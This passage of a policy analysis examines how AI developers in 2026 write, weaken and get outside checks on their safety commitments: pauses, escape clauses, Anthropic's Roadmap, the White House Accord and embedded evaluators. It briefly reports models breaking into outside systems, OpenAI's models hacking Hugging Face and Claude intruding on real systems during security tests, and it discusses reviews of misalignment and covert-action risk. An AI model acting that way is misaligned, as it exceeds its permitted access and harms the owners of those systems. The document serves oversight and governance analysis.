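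These delays give regulators evidence that a leading developer can stop some of its work and survive. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the August pause a positive sign and a possible guide to handling later safety concerns. She argued that developers should take as long as they need to meet a reasonable safety standard rather than wait for a fixed period. But OpenAI is rewriting the framework that led it to act on Astra, so the next model may not face the same rule.

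### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they present these limits as a way to keep people in control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit.

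Pachocki had outlined a similar plan eight days earlier. He suggested measuring models partly by perplexity, which is lower when a model better predicts the next piece of a text. Under his plan, developers would not cross a shared limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a specified milestone. One example he gave was a successor to current methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

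OpenAI's proposal is largely an attempt to solve an assurance game. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports OpenAI's argument that a company that slows down alone can't tell whether the others are doing the same. A common measure would help if outsiders could trust it. OpenAI has promised to publish its own perplexity figures, even though they are commercially sensitive, but it calculates them with internal code that nobody else can check.

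The measure also has technical weaknesses. Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its models became much more dangerous. Altman and Brockman would combine perplexity with other evaluations, which could help if developers agreed on those too.

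More importantly, Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that crossed it. If AI companies are playing a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement without inspection or penalties would leave *p* and a company's loss from a breach too low. Amodei, by contrast, wants public agencies or licensed outsiders to test models and be able to block their training or release.

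OpenAI could have made the proposal more convincing by binding itself first. For example, it could have named a limit, invited an outside evaluator to check its figures, and promised to stay below the limit for six months if two named rivals did the same. Those rivals would then have known what they would get by agreeing.

### Imitation or a common cause

Companies may change their policies in similar ways without influencing each other. By August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares, both faced a federal review process whose details were not public, and every major developer had reported recent cyber incidents. Any of these could have made the companies more careful. Fierce competition and a government keen on fast growth could also have led several companies to weaken their promises independently.

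A company might copy a rival because the rival's conduct now looks normal, or it might respond because the rival is free to move faster. The table lists evidence that would help to distinguish these two kinds of influence from a common cause affecting both companies.

| Evidence | If companies influence each other | If they share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Order of changes | Others change after one visible company does | They change at about the same time, in no regular order |
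| Wording | Rivals copy unusual details that serve no clear purpose | They reach similar rules in different words |
| Promises weakened | Those a rival has just dropped | Those that have become most costly, whoever drops them first |
| A retreat for a reason peculiar to one company | Others follow | Others keep their promises |
| Internal papers | Executives discuss the rival's decision | Executives discuss costs, customers or new laws |

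A company's retreat from a commitment would be especially useful evidence if its cause could not have affected rivals directly, such as the arrival of a new chief executive who disliked safety testing. Researchers could detect copying from shared wording, but they would also need internal papers to tell whether a company was responding to a faster rival.

The order of events gives only limited support to the claim that other companies followed Anthropic's retreat. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic withdrew its promise, so the withdrawal can't explain OpenAI's change. OpenAI might have taken the idea from a footnote about rivals that Anthropic added in October 2024, but it could also have thought of it independently. Meta and Google DeepMind published new versions of their frameworks on 7 and 17 April 2026, within eight weeks of Anthropic's rewrite. Those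 dates are consistent with imitation, but new laws gave both companies a reason to revise anyway, and the dates alone don't show when each company weakened its pause promise.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military work between 2024 and 2026. These reversals have a more obvious common cause, since governments were offering all four companies defence work. But according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model and lost a contract as a result. Companies under the same pressure can therefore still choose different policies.

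Restraint has not spread quickly either. Four days before OpenAI announced its two-week pause, Anthropic said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. OpenAI paused partly because its own models had broken into Hugging Face, a reason specific to OpenAI, so this case is close to the test described above. Anthropic did not follow at once. It delayed a model in November, but it had already held one back before OpenAI's pause, so OpenAI's example may not explain the delay.

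There is better evidence that leaders influence each other's public positions. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Altman replied that he agreed "with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. But Altman had already discussed the need to slow down in July, and agreeing in public is much easier than delaying a product.

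Researchers could get stronger evidence by asking staff at each company now which promises they expect it to keep over the next year, and how confident they are. If a rival then unexpectedly dropped a promise, the researchers could ask again within days, before other events changed the answers. If confidence fell most for that same promise, this would suggest that the rival's decision had influenced what staff expected. Researchers could then check whether the companies went on to revise their own commitments in the same way.

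Until such evidence exists, a company considering a retreat should allow for some chance that others will follow. Suppose that dropping a safeguard would add 1 percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe, and that each of four rivals has a 20% chance of dropping the same safeguard in response, which would add another point each time. The expected increase is then about 1.8 points. The company can reduce the extra 0.8 by giving a specific reason that its rivals can't also use and a date when it will restore the safeguard.

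## Writing commitments that allow for hard cases

A company can write an escape clause into its commitment, setting out in advance the acceptable reasons for suspending the promise, the consequences of doing so, and the date by which the promise must resume. Without such a clause, a company that finds its promise extremely hard to keep must keep it anyway, break it or rewrite it under pressure. But if the clause is too easy to use, the company has promised almost nothing.

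### Why an exit should cost something

The economist Susanne Lohmann studied this trade-off in 1992 with a model in which a government appoints a central banker who cares more about low inflation than it does. Inflation stays low on average, but the banker does too little to help when the economy suffers a severe shock. The government can dismiss the banker, but only at some loss to itself. It would accept that loss only in an extreme crisis, so the banker can ignore its complaints in ordinary times but gives way in a crisis to avoid being dismissed.

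An AI company could copy this arrangement. Its head of safety could block a release, and its chief executive could overrule that decision only by publishing the reasons and accepting a known penalty. The head of safety could then resist everyday commercial pressure, because the chief executive would overrule a block only when the delay had become very costly.

*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) applies similar reasoning to trade agreements. Governments promise low trade barriers without knowing how hard their industries will later push for protection. An escape clause lets a government temporarily raise a barrier without ending the agreement. Under the GATT, the main postwar trade agreement, a government that did this had to negotiate compensation with the exporting country or face equivalent barriers in return.

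In the model, a government that accepts the penalty for using the escape clause signals that it intends to comply in future, and it resumes cooperating in the next period. Governments use the clause constantly if the penalty is too low, so the agreement achieves little, while a penalty that is too high leads a government under severe pressure to abandon the agreement. Other governments tolerate the use of the clause, with its penalty, because they may need it themselves. Such a clause could therefore spare AI companies the cycle of retaliation that makes shared restraint fragile.

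Rosendorff and Milner also describe governments looking for easier ways out of their commitments. A government can, for example, accuse foreign exporters of unfair pricing and raise a barrier without providing the compensation that the escape clause requires. An AI company's easier way out is usually its power to amend or reinterpret its own framework. A company that can publish a weaker framework and apply it the same day, as Anthropic did in February 2026, has no reason to accept the burdens of using an escape clause. The clause will work only if amending the framework is at least as hard as using the clause, for instance because amendments need 90 days' notice and don't apply to models already in training.

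The comparison with trade has limits. Rosendorff and Milner assume that each country comes under pressure at different times, though they say shared pressure would not change their central result. AI developers often come under pressure together, for example when one releases a much better model, and several might drop the same safeguard in the same month. A company also cannot take back a stolen model, whereas a government can remove a mistaken tariff the following year.

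### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that a safeguard is worth 5 to society whenever a company keeps it, including 1.5 to the company itself. Keeping it costs the company 1, 2, 3 or 20, with equal probability, and the company learns the cost only after making its promise.

Under a strict rule, the company always keeps the safeguard. The average cost is 6.5, so society loses 1.5 on average. Without a promise, the company keeps the safeguard only when the cost is 1, because every other cost exceeds the company's own benefit. Society gains 4 in that case and nothing in the other three, an average of 1.

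Now suppose the company may drop the safeguard if it pays a penalty of 4. It will keep the safeguard whenever the cost is below 5.5, which is its own benefit plus the penalty it avoids. Society gains 4, 3 and 2 in the three cases where the cost is lowest and nothing in the fourth, an average of 2.25. The penalty doesn't lower this average because someone else gains the 4 that the company loses.

| Arrangement | Costs at which the company keeps the safeguard | Average value to society |
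|---|---|---|
| No promise | 1 | 1 |
| Escape clause, penalty of 1 | 1, 2 | 1.75 |
| Escape clause, penalty of 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 2.25 |
| Escape clause, penalty of 19 | 1, 2, 3, 20 | −1.5 |
| Strict rule | 1, 2, 3, 20 | −1.5 |

Any penalty between 1.5 and 18.5 gives the best result, so whoever drafts the clause needs only a rough idea of the costs. The form of the penalty also matters, because the average would fall to 1.25 if the company had to waste something worth 4, for example by leaving its chips idle.

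The company also has to be willing to sign. It loses an average of 1.5 under the escape clause and just over 5 under the strict rule, compared with making no promise. It will sign only if it gets at least as much in return as it would lose, perhaps from recruits, customers or matching promises by rivals. This fits Rosendorff and Milner's argument that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach.

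### When an escape clause stops working

Under a fixed penalty, the company gains nothing by exaggerating its costs, because it pays 4 whatever it claims. A drafter might still waive the penalty when the cost is 20, because charging a company for an extraordinary cost may seem unfair. But if nobody can check the cost, the company will claim it is 20 whenever it is really 2 or 3. It will then keep the safeguard only when the cost is 1, and the average falls back to 1, the same as if it had promised nothing.

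Bagwell and Staiger (2005), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, study trade agreements in which each government has private information about the political pressure it faces. An AI company likewise knows far more than outsiders about what a safeguard would cost. An auditor could help by catching some false claims. When the true cost is 3, the company saves 1.5 by lying, so if the auditor catches a quarter of false claims, the fine must exceed 6 to deter the lie.

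The company might also drop the safeguard secretly. If others notice only a quarter of the time, a penalty of 4 deters no better than a guaranteed penalty of 1, and the average falls to 1.75. An escape clause therefore works best for promises that outsiders can check.

A more serious problem arises if the safeguard prevents more harm when it costs more. Suppose it is still worth 5 when it costs 1, 2 or 3, but worth 30 when it costs 20. The strict rule now gives society an average of 4.75. The escape clause still gives 2.25, because the company pays to leave in the case where people most need protection.

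Under a promise to pause, a model that can do far more than its rivals is expensive to hold back and may also be the most dangerous. But some costs of keeping a promise have nothing to do with how dangerous the model is, such as those caused by a fire at a testing laboratory or a court order that blocks access to data. Companies should write escape clauses mainly for costs of that kind. For the most dangerous models, they should set the price of using the clause so high that nobody would pay it, or leave the clause out.

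### The clauses developers have written

Most clauses that AI companies have written or considered concern a different hard case, in which a less careful rival goes ahead. METR suggested one in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), its early description of what such policies should contain. The clause would allow a developer "in some scenarios" to continue making its models more capable without adequate protection, but only if it believed that other developers were creating unacceptably high risks and it had already tried every other way to prevent them, including lobbying intensively for regulation.

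The developer would then have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was using the clause and that its work was "no longer safe". Staff might resign, and regulators would have a signed statement that gave them a reason to intervene. These consequences are serious, perhaps too serious, because a company could avoid them by arguing that its model was safe after all. METR's wording also lets the developer judge whether it has exhausted the alternatives, and doesn't list the public among those it must tell.

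In April 2025 OpenAI added a section on "marginal risk" to its *Preparedness Framework*. If another company develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards in that capability area. It must first "rigorously confirm" that the other company has done this. It must also judge that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", acknowledge it publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's, sharing information to support that claim.

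Critics of the revised framework singled out this provision, Fortune (2025) reported. It is stricter than many alternatives, since it requires confirmation and a public statement and covers only the affected capability. But small choices of wording weaken it:

- In its announcement, OpenAI described a rival that "releases" a high-risk system. The framework has "develop or release", so a model that the rival is still keeping to itself could be enough.
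- "More protective than the other AI developer" ties OpenAI's minimum to the least careful company. If a rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could meet this condition with very weak ones.
- "Meaningfully increase" becomes easier to satisfy as the world gets more dangerous. If weaker safeguards at OpenAI would add 1 percentage point to the risk of an attack, they would double a risk of 1% but raise a risk of 10% by only a tenth. The added harm is the same.

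OpenAI may also be able to relax its safeguards without invoking the marginal-risk section or making the public statement it requires. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, routinely considers the existing risk from other companies' models when it decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough. A rival's careless release could therefore make OpenAI's safeguards look sufficient.

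Google DeepMind (2025) made a more general argument when it updated its framework in February. It called security a collective-action problem, in which the social value of one developer's protections "will be significantly reduced if not broadly applied across the field". This is a reason a company might make its security depend on what others do, but the argument leaves open how many others must act and what Google DeepMind would do if they didn't. Each company's security still has value when others are careless, because a model stolen from any one developer could do great harm.

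Google DeepMind has since raised its security standard for misuse risks. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) adds measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals or other non-state attackers. A newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the change but finds that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

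Under the appendix on competitors in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic has no duty to delay unless it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors. This is the reverse of an escape clause, under which a company must act unless it can show that an exception applies.

Anthropic's duty to delay when it is ahead also begins only with clear evidence of its lead, but ends once it "no longer" believes that the lead is significant. A drafter could fix this by requiring the same standard of evidence for ending the duty as for starting it. Anthropic does promise to acknowledge in its public risk reports when it considers a model's absolute risk significant, even if the model adds little to the total risk because of rivals' models. This resembles the admission METR wanted.

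Forethought, a research organisation, proposes in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* that a developer work out how fast it can safely improve its models and promise not to go faster. The promise would have an exception for cases where keeping it would make the developer fall behind "a demonstrably less cautious competitor". The word "demonstrably" puts the burden of proof on the developer, so a suspicion about the competitor isn't enough.

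| | METR's proposal | OpenAI's marginal-risk section | Anthropic's appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| If evidence about rivals is missing | The developer may act on its belief | Full safeguards still apply | No duty to delay |
| What the company must disclose | That its work is no longer safe, to staff, board and authorities | That it is changing its safeguards, to the public | Its analysis of competitors, if this partly justifies going ahead at high industry-wide risk |
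| Payment or other penalty | None | None | None |
| Date when the exception ends | None | None | None |

All three clauses rely on embarrassment to deter companies from using them. That may be enough for a company whose staff and customers care about safety, but the embarrassment is hard to predict and probably shrinks each time a company uses the clause. The missing end dates are easier to fix. A company that lowers its safeguards because of a rival could keep them low after the rival has improved, and nothing in OpenAI's section requires it to check.

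### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

After concluding that it could not keep its old binding rules by itself, Anthropic began publishing goals that it does not promise to meet. These goals, set out in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, cover security, safeguards against misuse, alignment (making models behave as intended) and policy. Anthropic has promised to grade its progress openly, and its risk reports must discuss any missed goals and changes to the Roadmap.

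Anthropic (2026) hopes that the Roadmap, like the old rules, will act as a "forcing function", pushing departments to work together on safety projects that might otherwise lose out to commercial ones. The company says it may change the Roadmap's goals but will try not to make them less ambitious just because it can't achieve them.

Each goal has a target date, and many have a stated confidence level. When Anthropic completes or substantially changes a goal, it moves the old version to an archive, *Previous goals* (2026), so readers can compare the result with the original wording. The table shows what had happened by 19 October 2026.

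| Goal | Original target | Stated confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | High | Two under way by 2 April |
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | High | Finished on 29 March |
| Plan a research environment with extreme security | 15 May 2026 | None given | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
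| Build a prototype that checks which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | None given | Met |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | None given | Listed as met on 8 July |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | High for some parts, moderate for others | Partly met, then retired |
| Find ways around its own safeguards better than outsiders can | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | Met on 6 October 2026 |

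The last of these is the most impressive. Anthropic pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, and it wanted an internal method at least as good as all of them combined. It built an automated system and compared it with the outsiders' work between April and September on eight questions about biological weapons, using three generations of the filters that block such questions. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and filter, and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the outsiders had weeks or months.

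Anthropic had expected this to be a hard research problem, so finishing almost three months early is an achievement. But the goal covered both chemical and biological weapons, and the results Anthropic describes concern only the biological filters. Anthropic also judged for itself that its findings were more substantial overall. A better way to find weaknesses in a filter makes people safer only once the company has fixed them.

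Anthropic handled the delay to its secure research environment fairly well. It announced the new date ten days before the original date and explained that it was moving staff to a broader set of security improvements it thought would do more good. It also disclosed early doubts that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. When it reported the result in October, it acknowledged that it had not focused on the physical security controls planned for the full project.

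The goal on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave, went less well. Anthropic kept the public text up to date and used interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, in its assessments. But it tested its arguments for the models' alignment less extensively than it had intended, and this testing seems to fall under the part of the goal in which it had high confidence. Anthropic also stopped routinely checking a sample of its training data against the constitution, because the check had found nothing that other reviews missed.

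These may have been sensible decisions, but Anthropic announced them 18 days after the target date and retired the goal without setting another for alignment. In July it had also made what it called a clarification to its 90-day deadline for publishing a new constitution. The 90 days originally started with an internal update, but now start when Anthropic deploys a model trained on the updated text, which could be much later.

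The archive makes all these changes easy to find, which is a clear advantage over a framework full of vague promises. In its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI values the added transparency but points out that the Roadmap still relies largely on Anthropic's own reporting. On balance, GovAI thinks honesty about constraints is better than retaining commitments that a company won't follow.

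Anthropic could make its grades more informative by giving probabilities. A reader can't tell whether "moderate confidence" means 50% or 75%. If a company gave 20 goals an 80% chance each, it would be expected to meet about 16. Meeting only 10 would suggest overconfidence, and meeting all 20 might mean the goals were too easy.

A larger weakness is that missing a goal has no effect on which models Anthropic may train or release. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the company has almost no meaningful commitments left about releases, and that being unable to state any red lines "is not a good sign". This matters because Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but it aims to complete only "a strong majority" of its broad set of security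 improvements by 1 July 2027.

Anthropic could connect the two by promising that, if a model reached that level before the most important items were complete, it would restrict the model to a few secured uses until those items were finished. It could then keep flexible dates for projects whose difficulty is hard to predict and still have a firm rule for when an unfinished project became dangerous.

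### A checklist for drafting an escape clause

The invented company Larkfield promised to let an outside laboratory finish testing each frontier model for biological weapons risks before release. It could have added a clause like this one.

| Term | What the company must settle | Larkfield's clause |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which event allows the exception, and how others can confirm it | The laboratory closes or loses its licence, and no other qualified laboratory can finish within 60 days |
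| Decider | Who approves it, and what they stand to gain | Two outside directors who own no shares; the chief executive may apply but not vote |
| Notice | Who learns of it, and how long beforehand | A public notice 14 days before release, with the directors' reasons |
| Price | What the company gives up, and who receives it | All revenue from the model until testing ends, paid to a research fund that Larkfield doesn't control |
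| Expiry | When the exception ends, and how often the company may use it | 90 days after release, with no extension, and once in any two years |
| Return to full compliance | What happens if the company still can't comply | Larkfield takes the model off sale until the tests are complete |

The trigger should be something the company can't bring about itself. If "the tests are running late" were enough, Larkfield could send the laboratory its model late and then claim the exception. The clause should also exclude cases where the model's danger is the reason for the delay. If early tests suggest that the model could help make a weapon, Larkfield should not be able to use the exception, even if its laboratory then closes.

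If the trigger concerns a rival, the company should name the rival to the decider and supply evidence about the rival's safeguards. It should also set a minimum standard for its own safeguards. Otherwise two companies could each relax a safeguard because the other had done so, or both could lower their safeguards to just above those of the worst company in the industry.

Larkfield's price removes most of the commercial reason to release early but still allows early release for other reasons, such as when a model could help hospitals during an epidemic. Because the payments continue until testing ends, the company has a reason to finish quickly, which a single fee would not give it. Larkfield could still win customers from its rivals during those 90 days, but limiting the number of customers would reduce that advantage.

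An escape clause should never cover a step that the company can't reverse, because the company has to be able to return to full compliance. Larkfield can take a model off sale, but if it had published the model's weights, anyone could keep using them.

Before adopting the clause, Larkfield should test it on about 20 invented cases, some based on its own past delays. Several people who didn't draft it, including a critic, should decide separately whether the exception applies in each case. When two researchers scored the White House commitments, they disagreed on almost a quarter of the verdicts. If Larkfield's reviewers disagree that often, its managers will be able to find a favourable interpretation whenever they want one, so the company should rewrite the trigger before it makes the promise.

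## Who checks compliance inside and outside the company

Larkfield's escape clause relies on two outside directors to make the decision and a laboratory to run the tests. They would be of little use if Larkfield could hide evidence from them or replace them. To make a promise credible, a checker needs access to information, appointment and pay that the company doesn't control, freedom to publish, and authority to stop a release. Few bodies have all four, but several can work together. For example, an evaluator that can't stop a release may publish a finding that persuades the board to stop it.

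### Checks by the company's own staff

A company can put one senior person in charge of keeping its commitments, as Anthropic does. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's current policy as also having veto points for big advances in capability, held by the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

A responsible officer usually has excellent access to information, because colleagues can't easily refuse to answer their questions. But the chief executive often decides the officer's pay and can replace them, and an officer who also runs research has to judge their own department's work. The officer is more independent if only the board can appoint or dismiss them, and if they can report a breach to the board without asking the chief executive.

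An internal audit team checks whether the safeguards a company has announced work. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a gap in one of its misuse filters that it had failed to notice for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). Anthropic then had to raise its earlier rating of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Auditors who regularly sent forbidden questions through every product might have found the gap much sooner. Auditors should report to the board, because managers have little reason to look for faults in systems they have already described as working.

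Employees often learn of a breach before auditors do. But a reporting channel like Anthropic's anonymous one is useful only if management acts on the reports. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a September 2026 New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

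Staff also have to believe that they won't lose their jobs for speaking up. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned that autumn and argued that the industry needed a different culture as well as new rules. Mowshowitz reports in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the same week. The three had worked closely on an outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and the stated reason was that they had shared information improperly. OpenAI may have been right about that, but their colleagues now have a reason to say less to outsiders. A company could rebuild some confidence by sending staff reports straight to an outside director and publishing how many it received, how many it upheld and how long each took.

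### Boards, trusts and foundations

A board can stop a release, but most of what it knows comes from management, and in an ordinary company shareholders elect it. Anthropic and OpenAI have each created a structure meant to reduce investors' control.

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust own no stake in the company and choose their own successors. Under the design Anthropic published in 2023, the Trust can elect a majority of the board, but a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without its consent. The Trust has a say over decisions that Anthropic justifies by citing its rivals' risks, but otherwise it influences releases mostly through the directors it elects.

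OpenAI's structure gives a safety body more direct authority. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled the company and appointed its directors since a restructuring in October 2025. The Foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee that can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even one that OpenAI's framework would permit. OpenAI accepted these terms in agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

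The committee's independence is less certain than its authority. At the time of the restructuring, nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, though the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, did not. The Foundation has no private owners to enrich, but it held about a quarter of the company's shares, so a delay that lowered OpenAI's value would leave it with less to spend on its charitable work.

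### The White House Accord's four layers

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Trump called morally binding. They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control, described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The last column lists questions that those terms don't settle.

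| Layer | What companies should have | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitoring of models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and measures to stop them hacking other systems | How much risk is too much |
| Internal checking | A team that confirms the controls work and that someone fixes any faults | Whom the team answers to |
| External audit | An independent auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work | Who chooses and pays the auditor, and what it may see and publish |
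| Board oversight | An independent committee that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure faults are fixed | Whether the committee must stop a release, and how quickly a fault needs fixing |

The accord created no regulatory requirements. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while David Sacks, an AI adviser to the president, presented it as companies accepting responsibility. The text does not rule out later laws.

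Several layers of checking could catch far more faults than one if they fail for different reasons. If the internal team, the external auditor and the board committee each miss 20% of faults, independently of one another, only 0.8% will escape all three. But if management keeps one fault in ten out of all the records they see, nearly 11% will go undetected, and more careful checking could not bring that below 10%. The accord would therefore do more good if it guaranteed the auditor and the committee their own access to staff and raw data.

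The loose wording also makes it easy for a company to say that it has complied. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented the four outside assessments it announced in November as supporting its commitments under the accord. OpenAI chose the assessors and agreed the scope of each assessment with them. These assessments may satisfy the accord, but a company could do much less and still satisfy its wording.

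### METR's October review

In August 2026 Anthropic published its *Risk Report*, a 186-page assessment of the risks from its models. One section concerns misalignment in high-stakes settings, the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions where it could do serious harm. The contents list gives eight claims in support of the company's conclusion, including that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly and that undetected misalignment that is severe and pervasive is very unlikely.

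Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. They saw nothing beyond the internal version of the report, and called their review "relatively lightweight". They could therefore judge whether Anthropic's argument was sound if its evidence was as described, but could not check the evidence. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk was low.

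Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or veto its publication. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its comments and kept all their conclusions. But a veto can still mislead the public, because people see only the reviews that the company didn't block. Suppose a company commissions ten reviews, three of them damning, and blocks two of those three. The public sees eight reviews, only one of them damning, and doesn't know about the other two. Jurkovic and colleagues partly guarded against this by disclosing the veto at the top of their review.

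METR reviewed another part of Anthropic's reporting twice in 2026, with better access each time than it had for the October review.

| Published | Subject | What METR saw | What METR concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | AI automating research (February report) | The report and some non-public material | The risk was very low, but Anthropic's evidence did not establish this |
| October | Misalignment (August report) | The internal report only | The risk was low, but the methodology was open to question |
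| November | AI automating research (August report) | A private version of the report and extensive non-public data | The risk was low, but Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

In the May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR also thought the survey was too small and too crudely worded to provide much evidence about the overall risk. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion mainly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, and it expected Anthropic to revise the report in response.

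The November finding matters most for compliance, because a developer's duties often depend on whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says only that a crossing was plausible, so Anthropic may still have been right. But someone who had read only the published report would have found it much harder to question Anthropic's judgment.

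Outsiders can't easily check METR's reasoning. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic on a companion study of how much AI was speeding up the company's work, and Anthropic then redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). For the November review, though, METR had the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the review's findings depended heavily on what was missing, so that they could judge how much they were taking on trust.

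Preparing for outside review can also help a company find problems it had missed. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests. The next month, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, staff found a fourth case in a set that the search had missed and METR had not yet examined. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

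### Evaluators with desks in the building

The October review ran on terms that Anthropic was already replacing. In September Amodei had promised "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators, whose job would include verifying that the company kept its safety commitments. Gyges (2026) quotes the pledge in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that on 15 October six METR employees received desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what Anthropic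 removed.

Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is setting up three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in that tier, reviewing the part of the August report on chemical and biological weapons. At the end of November Johnson reported that METR, SecureBio and Accenture all had "employee-like access". Either Anthropic had greatly widened SecureBio's and Accenture's access within six weeks, or the description overstates it.

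Sam Altman had also promised employee-like access in September, but the agreements OpenAI signed two months later fall well short of that. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the nonprofit's access during its six-week pilot "is not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce will examine OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. OpenAI had to approve each person on Transluce's team, decides whether to grant requests for more access, and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

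Some of the terms are good, though. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI. It will publish which access requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, and it can take disputes directly to the Safety and Security Committee. The committee will also receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, so the one body with clear authority to halt a release will have evidence that management didn't select.

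Apollo Research, a group that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly. One limit is that Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, although Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

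Apollo must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with employees who are not on an approved list, and no assessor can read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. The rule on confirmation protects OpenAI from rumours. But an employee who wants to report a broken promise would have to do so with the company's knowledge, which defeats much of the purpose of talking to an outsider.

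None of the four assessors has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and this is the most important gap. METR will look for misbehaviour in one large training run, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers.

| Body | Greatest strength | Main weakness |
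|---|---|---|
| Responsible officer | Sees nearly everything | Often depends on the chief executive for the job |
| Internal audit | Can test safeguards every day | Can't publish or stop anything |
| Staff reporting channel | Reveals what records omit | Staff may fear for their jobs |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees have no stake in the company | Acts mostly through the directors it elects |
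| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can halt a release | Belongs to a foundation that owns a large share of OpenAI |
| METR at Anthropic | Broad access, and no veto on its findings | Anthropic chose it and could end the arrangement |
| Assessors at OpenAI | Can disclose the limits on their work | Narrow tasks, with access that OpenAI controls |

### What happened in the chemical industry

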